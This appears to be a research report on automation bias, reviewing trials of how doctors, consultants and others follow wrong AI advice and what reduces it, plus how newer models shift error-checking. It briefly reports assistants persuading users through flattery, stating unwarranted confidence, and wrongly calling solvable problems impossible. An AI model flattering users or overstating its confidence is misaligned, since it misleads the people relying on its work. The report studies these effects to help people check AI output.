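Expertise might reduce projection or increase it. Professionals can recognise some of an assistant's mistakes in their field, which the online volunteers mostly could not do. But they also know better than outsiders which tasks people in their field find easy, and that is a misleading guide to which tasks an assistant does well. An experiment could test which effect is larger by asking professionals and novices to predict an assistant's accuracy on the same professional tasks, before and after they see some of its work.

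Such an experiment might find more than one cause. A consultant might hand the analysis to GPT-4 because it had done well on harder work, and so have no answer of their own. They might then find its explanation convincing and see no reason to spend another half hour on the interviews. The remedy depends on which cause matters most, however. If it is projection, people need to learn where the assistant fails. If it is the effort of checking, they need easier checks or stronger reasons to make them. If it is the lack of an independent answer, they need to do some of the work before they see the assistant's.

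## Measures tested against following wrong advice

A measure against wrong advice should make people less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, without making them less likely to change a wrong answer to a right one. A trial that includes only cases where the assistant is wrong cannot show whether a measure does this. Anything that makes people use the assistant less, including turning it off, will look good on those cases.

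### Fewer harmful switches or just less reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide realistic numbers for both kinds of switch. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They could change their own answer after seeing it.

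The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Out of every 100 answers, they switched about 15 from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. When the system was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer 35% of the time. The system was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers.

The table starts from these figures and adds two hypothetical measures, one that prevents a third of all switches and one that prevents a third of harmful switches but no others. The last two columns assume that the assistant is always wrong and that, without a measure, doctors still give up 35% of their right answers.

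| Per 100 cases | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Right in the end | Harmful switches if the assistant is always wrong | Right in the end if it is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Assistant, no measure | 15 | 3 | 83 | 25 | 46 |
| A third fewer switches of both kinds | 10 | 2 | 79 | 17 | 54 |
| A third fewer harmful switches only | 15 | 2 | 84 | 17 | 54 |

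If the assistant is always wrong, the two measures give identical results. On the mix of cases the doctors saw, the first would lead to four fewer right answers in every 100, and the second to one more. Even a well-targeted measure adds little when the assistant is usually right, so it is worth using only if it takes few resources or prevents serious errors.

### Answering before seeing the advice

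People who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the assistant's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. In one design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the other two, they had to click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI got this right 75% of the time.

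| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion shown with a reflection step | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The middle column follows from the other two because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. The reflection steps undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but lowered accuracy by about five points when the suggestion was right. They therefore did more than reduce reliance on all suggestions equally, but the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. If the same rates held for a better AI, the steps would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

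No design did significantly better than the others, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. Participants found the AI more complex to use with the reflection steps.

A trial with doctors found no overall benefit from answering before consulting the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or only after writing down their own answers. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

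The trial contained no deliberately planted errors, and GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%. It therefore measures the drawback of answering first when the assistant is usually right, but provides little evidence on whether answering first protects doctors when the assistant is wrong. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing GPT-4's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

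The trial also exposed a flaw in how the doctors consulted GPT-4. Those who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and this influenced GPT-4's diagnoses even though it had instructions to analyse the case independently. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the chat did not include a doctor's answers.

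In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 21 model configurations and 61 published cases. When the prompt contained a clinician's list of diagnoses that omitted the right one, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way. A simpler precaution is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis elsewhere and give the assistant only the case.

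Researchers have also tested reflection steps on written work, which is closer to what the consultants did. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 online participants to review an AI's plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

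People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests that a reflection step can feel useful without improving results.

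### Warnings and lessons about failures

General warnings have a poor record. They did not protect Skitka's students or BCG's consultants, and doctors in Pakistan still followed flawed recommendations after 20 hours of training. A warning that an assistant "can make mistakes" does not help people decide which answers to check, so they can only distrust all of them more or carry on as before.

More specific lessons describe the kinds of task on which an assistant fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why earlier lessons by Mozannar and colleagues had not made people more accurate when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5, although the lessons had done so when people worked with an image-recognition model. In their own user study, Stringham and colleagues found that lessons helped people predict when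 a language model would fail, even on a task where the lessons had not made people more accurate.

The two results are compatible, because someone who knows that the AI is likely to be wrong may still not know the right answer. Most of BCG's consultants would not have had this problem, since they could have solved the case alone.

Such lessons can cover only errors that fall into a pattern. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so a lesson on it would not have prepared people for the other 89%.

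People who avoid the assistant on a type of problem also lose its right answers. If it gets one in three of those problems wrong, they lose two right answers for every wrong one they avoid. Avoiding it improves accuracy only for people who would get more than two-thirds of the problems right by themselves.

Telling people the right answer after each decision worked better. Jones and colleagues found that it raised reliance on an accurate assistant and lowered reliance on an inaccurate one. But their assistants were always right or always wrong, so participants only had to learn whether to trust theirs at all. If an assistant is good at some tasks and bad at similar ones, people would have to learn this separately for each kind of task.

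Advice to professionals often goes beyond the evidence from these trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis treatment, advises doctors to practice with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and to pause whenever the AI conflicts with what they see at the bedside. Both measures are plausible, but none of the trials described here tested either one with doctors.

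### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, although they are supposed to let people find its flaw. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

The form of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges below reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

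| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot errors, but the table gives little support for that. These radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, but accepted correct ones more often. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave short answers. On cases where its accuracy did not depend on the format, seeing the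 reasoning did not significantly help the radiologists.

The ranked list did worst on both counts. Doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but five named options may make the list seem complete. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases in this format and only four with step-by-step reasoning, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in both formats.

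Citations could help more than explanations because they point to something outside the assistant's text. In the dermatology study, doctors rated whether each source supported the system's answer. The system was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 66% of the rest.

Doctors were also misled mainly when a cited source seemed to support the system's wrong answer. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only eight of 23 if one did. They accepted right advice 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. But the pattern suggests that citations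 make doctors rely more on the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

### Showing doubt or declining to answer

An assistant that signals doubt only where it is likely to be wrong could keep people from switching to its wrong answers without discouraging helpful switches. Buçinca and colleagues tested an AI that stated its confidence when it was unsure, and people did no better with it than with explanations alone. But reliability cues did help the doctors in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues.

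A stronger version withholds doubtful answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 hospital clinicians who treated patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI made a separate prediction for each condition. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers judged the prediction potentially harmful.

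| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the unneeded treatments that wrong advice had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as before. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, as mammogram readers may have done with unmarked films. Yet every clinician in this group had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn attention to the other conditions.

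Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered fully when the AI deferred, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

This was close to a best case because the researchers used the right diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real assistant has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, and any right answer it withholds can't correct a professional's mistake. Agarwal and colleagues proposed dividing the X-rays so that the radiologist reads some cases without AI, which avoids the problem of silence.

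### Checking outside the conversation

Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants' chats recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another AI's output. Their study tested neither measure.

Jones and colleagues provide indirect support for leaving the conversation. They found that an assistant arguing its case in a chat was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer it recommended. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion. Someone who reads a document instead gets no flattery and no new arguments in response to objections.

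The nearest evidence on an AI reviewer comes from a system that checks people's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software that reviewed clinicians' decisions during real visits and marked serious problems in red. Over time, clinicians who saw these alerts made fewer of the mistakes that triggered them. But those who left the most alerts unresolved were making more of these mistakes again towards the end of the study, so a reviewer helps only if people act on what it finds.

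Reviewing another AI's work is harder, because two models may make the same mistake. A reviewer that sees the first answer may also repeat it, as GPT-4 did with the doctors' diagnoses. Suppose 20 of 100 memos are wrong, and a fairly good reviewer flags 12 of those along with eight correct ones. The writers have to recheck only 20 memos, but eight of those checks are wasted and eight wrong memos still get through.

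Human reviewers need to see the source material as well as the finished text, because a well-written memo can hide a wrong answer, as it did in BCG's experiment.

### What would have sent the consultants back to the interviews

A measure that made consultants read the interviews themselves, instead of relying on the spreadsheet or GPT-4, would have helped on the Kleding case.

A 30-second wait or a general warning would probably not have stopped consultants from following GPT-4's wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning might have made matters worse, since many consultants already found GPT-4's reasons convincing. Citations could have led them to the right pages, but a genuine quotation in favour of the wrong brand could also have reassured them. Displaying GPT-4's confidence would have worked only if that confidence had been low for this case.

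Asking what the recommendation took for granted fits the case better, because it might have revealed that the recommendation relied on the spreadsheet alone. A lesson on failures could also have worked if it had covered cases where interviews change the meaning of the figures. But BCG would have had to know about that weakness in advance, and it knew here only because its researchers had built the case around it.

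The most direct remedy is to have consultants choose a brand before opening GPT-4, because they would then have to use the source material. The consultants who used GPT-4 most selectively were also the most accurate, but they chose that approach themselves rather than being assigned it. Choosing a brand first is not enough, however. If 84% of consultants had started with the right brand and then given it up as often as the dermatology doctors gave up right answers, only about 55% would have finished with it, which is lower than the score of either group that had GPT-4.

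The consultants would also have needed a rule for disagreements, such as rereading the interviews whenever GPT-4 recommended a different brand, without first asking it to defend its choice. None of these trials tested that combination, and it would have used up much of the time GPT-4 saved. Consultants without the prompting overview saved only seven minutes on average.

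## How stronger models have moved the boundary since 2023

The consultants would need less protection if the assistant now picked the right brand. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Kleding case with a later model, although it would require little more than the spreadsheet, the interviews and some repeated attempts. The result would need careful interpretation because the experiment is now well known, and a model trained since 2023 may have been trained on text saying that the interviews change the answer.

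### Business cases from GPT-4 Turbo to 2026

The closest substitute for a rerun of the BCG experiment is *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist and had a language model grade other models' answers against it. Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers, had also worked on the BCG experiment. The oldest model they tested was GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the model the consultants used.

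| Model | Average share of checklist met | Answers that met the whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

A current model would therefore probably pick the right brand more often than GPT-4 did, but neither column shows how often. The checklists average about 14 items, so a memo that recommended the wrong brand might miss only one item and still score 93%. The stricter measure can undercount correct picks, because a memo with the right brand fails if it leaves out one supporting point.

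Two of the weaker results come from work that resembles the Kleding case. On finance questions, three leading models averaged 85.9% when the company was real but 70.9% when it was fictional, as Kleding is. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had learned about the real companies from public filings and news. Among the kinds of work with at least three questions, the models did worst at identifying business opportunities, averaging 70.9% on only four questions.

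BCG's researchers also tailored their case to a weakness in GPT-4. A team that put the same effort into a 2026 model could probably find a weakness in it too. If a new model solved the Kleding case, it would show that this trap no longer worked.

Consultants would still find it hard to guess which cases contain a trap. Patel and colleagues found that a question's discipline and type together explained only about 5% of the variation in the models' scores, so knowing that a question is about strategy, or that it involves numbers, does little to help predict whether a model will answer it well.

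### Whole job tasks

The case questions came with all the material a model needed. In ordinary work, someone also has to find the right files, notice what is missing and produce a finished document. Mercor, a company that sells professionals' evaluations of AI, tests models on this kind of work with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from consulting, investment banking and corporate law.

Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led on the consulting tasks with an average score of 84.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 75.2%. Mercor also reports that Opus 5.5 completed 73.5% of tasks across all three professions at the first attempt. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists a best score of 59.1%, by a different model, on its own version of the test. Scores depend on the test set-up as well as the model.

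Models struggled with exact figures in an earlier Mercor test, which gave them source documents and asked for a written analysis. Mercor's *Best AI models for consulting associates (June 2026)* (2026) describes a task in which a model had to group restaurants on a food delivery app by revenue and loyalty, count each group and propose a change that would balance the groups. The top model met one of 14 criteria. It proposed the right change, but got every cutoff and count leading up to it wrong. A manager who checked only the recommendation would have passed this work, whereas in the Kleding case the recommendation itself was wrong. The best model in the Mercor test averaged 66.9%, but none of the models listed was as recent as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

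Newer models also do badly at building financial models in spreadsheets. On Snorkel AI's benchmark of 101 such tasks, the best reported pass rate is 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra. The same model did far better at theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3.

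Few people would expect a model that can do the physics to fail at the spreadsheets. The gap is partly due to grading, because a physics problem needed only the right final answer, while a spreadsheet has many parts that can go wrong. Even so, an employer who judged GPT-6 Astra by its physics would expect too much of its spreadsheets, as human projection predicts.

AI models now do well on some tasks they used to fail. Margondai and colleagues list unfamiliar puzzles among the tasks where people keep a clear advantage, partly because leading models scored under 5% on a test called ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in 2025. But GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that hard mathematics was also "famously outside the frontier until recently". Professionals who learned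 in 2023 where an assistant fails may now be avoiding it on work it does well, so guidance about failures should include the date and the model's name.

### Right on one attempt and wrong on the next

A model may do a task correctly on one attempt and get it wrong on the next, so not every task falls clearly on one side of the frontier. Mercor (2026) found that on some tasks a model searched through messy messages and worked out the missing information in one run but did not look for it in another. Even the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four attempts in 56.3% of tasks.

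This resembles the problem in the Kleding case, where the crucial details were in the interviews. A consultant who tried a current model on a similar case might see it use the interviews properly and reasonably conclude that it could handle such work, but the same model might rely on the spreadsheet instead in the next case.

Models are inconsistent even on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all four variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal,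 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of the five, at 92.4%.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly in four attempts. About 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, so the results are more relevant to people who give an assistant charts or photographs than to people who give it text.

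Repeating a task can expose random errors. Suppose an assistant gets a certain task right three times in four, and its attempts are independent. When its first answer is wrong, a second attempt has a 75% chance of being right and so disagreeing with the first. A professional who sees the disagreement knows to look more closely, but will also have to recheck a quarter of the first answers that were right.

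Asking a model the same question again does not expose a mistake it makes every time. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian picked this example to illustrate its test, so it does not show how common such errors are, but comparing answers from the three companies' models would not have revealed this one, because all nine agreed.

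On business cases, different models more often make different mistakes. Patel and colleagues raised the average score from 88.4% for the best single model to 92.8% by taking the best of three models' answers to each question. To get that gain in practice, a professional would have to recognise the best of the three answers.

### Whether assistants signal their limits

Professionals would not need to know where the boundary is if assistants reliably warned them when a task crossed it. Suppose two assistants each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 15 others and declines the remaining 15, so about 82% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives one wrong answer and declines 29 questions, so nearly 99% of its answers are right, and users know to look elsewhere when it declines.

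Margondai and colleagues write that human experts usually know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. They cite Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right, and Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that standard training and testing reward models for guessing confidently rather than admitting they don't know. This evidence predates GPT-6, but two GPT-6 models were also overconfident when they judged whether text contained invented claims.

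A model that declined to answer whenever it lacked a fact would not solve the whole problem. GPT-4 had the interviews when it recommended the wrong Kleding brand, so such a model might still have made the same recommendation confidently.

Models can also look for missing information instead of declining. In Mercor's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched through messages on 93.1% of runs. Claude models searched slightly less often but generally made better use of what they found. But when a model does not look, the user may not find out. If a consultant receives a finished memo with no sign that the model skipped the interview file, they have no particular reason to check that file. Similarly, nothing prompted Skitka's students to look for events that their aid had not flagged.

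Models can also wrongly report that a problem is impossible. When Chandra and colleagues ran the physics problems without web access, GPT-6 Astra failed on four, two of which it had called impossible to solve. A user who believed it would have given up on two problems that had answers.

### What rarer errors do to checking

Until assistants reliably flag their own mistakes, people have to find them, and that gets harder as the mistakes become rarer. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application when they had a more accurate AI. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see. In the physics test, two of the weaker models applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice. Chandra and colleagues describe the errors of Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, as subtle. On one problem, it took its starting data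 from a related paper although the question specified different data.

The number of errors that get through depends on both trends:

missed errors = errors × (1 − share caught)

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases, an older assistant makes 300 errors and its users catch half of them, so 150 get through. A newer one makes 30 errors and its users catch only 10%, so 27 get through. The finished work is much better, with errors in 2.7% of cases instead of 15%. But each error the newer assistant makes has a 90% chance of getting through, up from 50%.

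In this example, the newer assistant makes only 30 errors, so the users could have stopped checking altogether and still ended up with fewer errors than before. Stopping would do more harm to people who had checked well, because they had been catching more errors.

| Share of the older assistant's errors caught | Missed with the older assistant (300 errors) | Missed with the newer one (30 errors, 10% caught) |
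|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 27 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 |
| 95% | 15 | 27 |

A team that used to catch 95% of errors would miss more of them with the better assistant. A less careful team could also miss more if it took on more work. With six times as many cases, it would miss 162 errors with the newer assistant instead of 27, more than the 150 it missed with the older one. The errors may also become more serious if people hand over riskier tasks, as Gans's model suggests they might. In the first row, total harm would increase if each missed error did more than about 5.6 times as much harm as before.

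The fall in the catch rate from 50% to 10% is an assumption. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign professionals to assistants that make the same kinds of mistake at different rates, then compare the professionals' catch rates. Most existing trials with seeded errors put them in a large share of cases, such as three out of six for the doctors in Pakistan, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone who meets one error in 33 cases.

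Checking every case also takes too much time for the few errors it catches at these rates. Users of the newer assistant review 1,000 cases to catch three errors, which works out to about 56 hours per error at ten minutes a case. They would do better to spend that time on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and check those thoroughly enough to catch far more than 10% of the errors.

### When the checker is wrong

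As models improve, it becomes less safe to assume, as this report has so far, that a person who corrects the assistant is right. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's answers, they thought it had made errors on several problems besides the one it failed. They consulted the experts who had written those problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these mistakes, GPT-6 Astra's answers to all of the disputed problems proved to be right.

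Nobody in this test of AI was relying on the model's answers for their work, but the test shows how a professional reviewing a strong assistant could introduce errors. A reviewer who trusted the original solutions would have replaced the model's right answers with wrong ones.

Even a small rate of mistaken corrections can make checking harmful. Suppose the reviewers in the 1,000-case example wrongly change 1% of the assistant's right answers. With the older assistant, they spoil seven right answers but fix 150 wrong ones. With the newer one, they spoil about ten and fix only three, so checking makes the work less accurate.

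How much weight people should give their own view when they disagree with an assistant depends on how accurate each of them is. In the notation of the switch formula, where h is the person's accuracy and a is the assistant's, and if their errors are unrelated:

odds that the assistant is the one who is right = a(1 − h) / ((1 − a)h)

Unaided consultants on the Kleding case were right 84% of the time. When a professional with that accuracy disagrees with an assistant that is right half the time, and one of them has the correct answer, it is the assistant in only 16% of cases. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, that figure rises to 90%. A professional whose skill hasn't changed should therefore go from usually overruling the assistant to usually suspecting their own work.

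But the formula requires the assistant's accuracy on the particular kind of task, and users often know only its average accuracy. A professional who has learned that the assistant is usually right when they disagree will then defer to it even on the kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. Better models could make this mistake more tempting, because they give people more evidence for deferring.

Stronger models also make it harder to run experiments on harmful advice. Researchers count a harmful switch when someone changes from the answer in the answer key to a different one. If the key is wrong and the assistant is right, they record a helpful switch as harmful. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, that found errors in the answers to 6.5% of its questions. If a model were right 98% of the time on a test with that error rate, about three-quarters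 of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the key.

Disagreements can also arise because a question is ambiguous. Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted more than one answer. With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. That problem involved what they call "some play on the terms in the prompt". Business questions leave more room for ambiguity than physics questions do. If a current model recommended a different Kleding brand from the one in BCG's answer key, graders might need to consider its reasons before marking it wrong.

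Rereading the interviews whenever the assistant recommends a different brand would still make sense with a stronger model, because this rule does not presume which side is mistaken. The physics researchers similarly sent disputed problems back to the people who wrote them. But they describe re-examining the solutions only where GPT-6 Astra's answer had seemed wrong. If the model and an expert had made the same mistake on another problem, nobody would have had a reason to check it, because their answers agreed.
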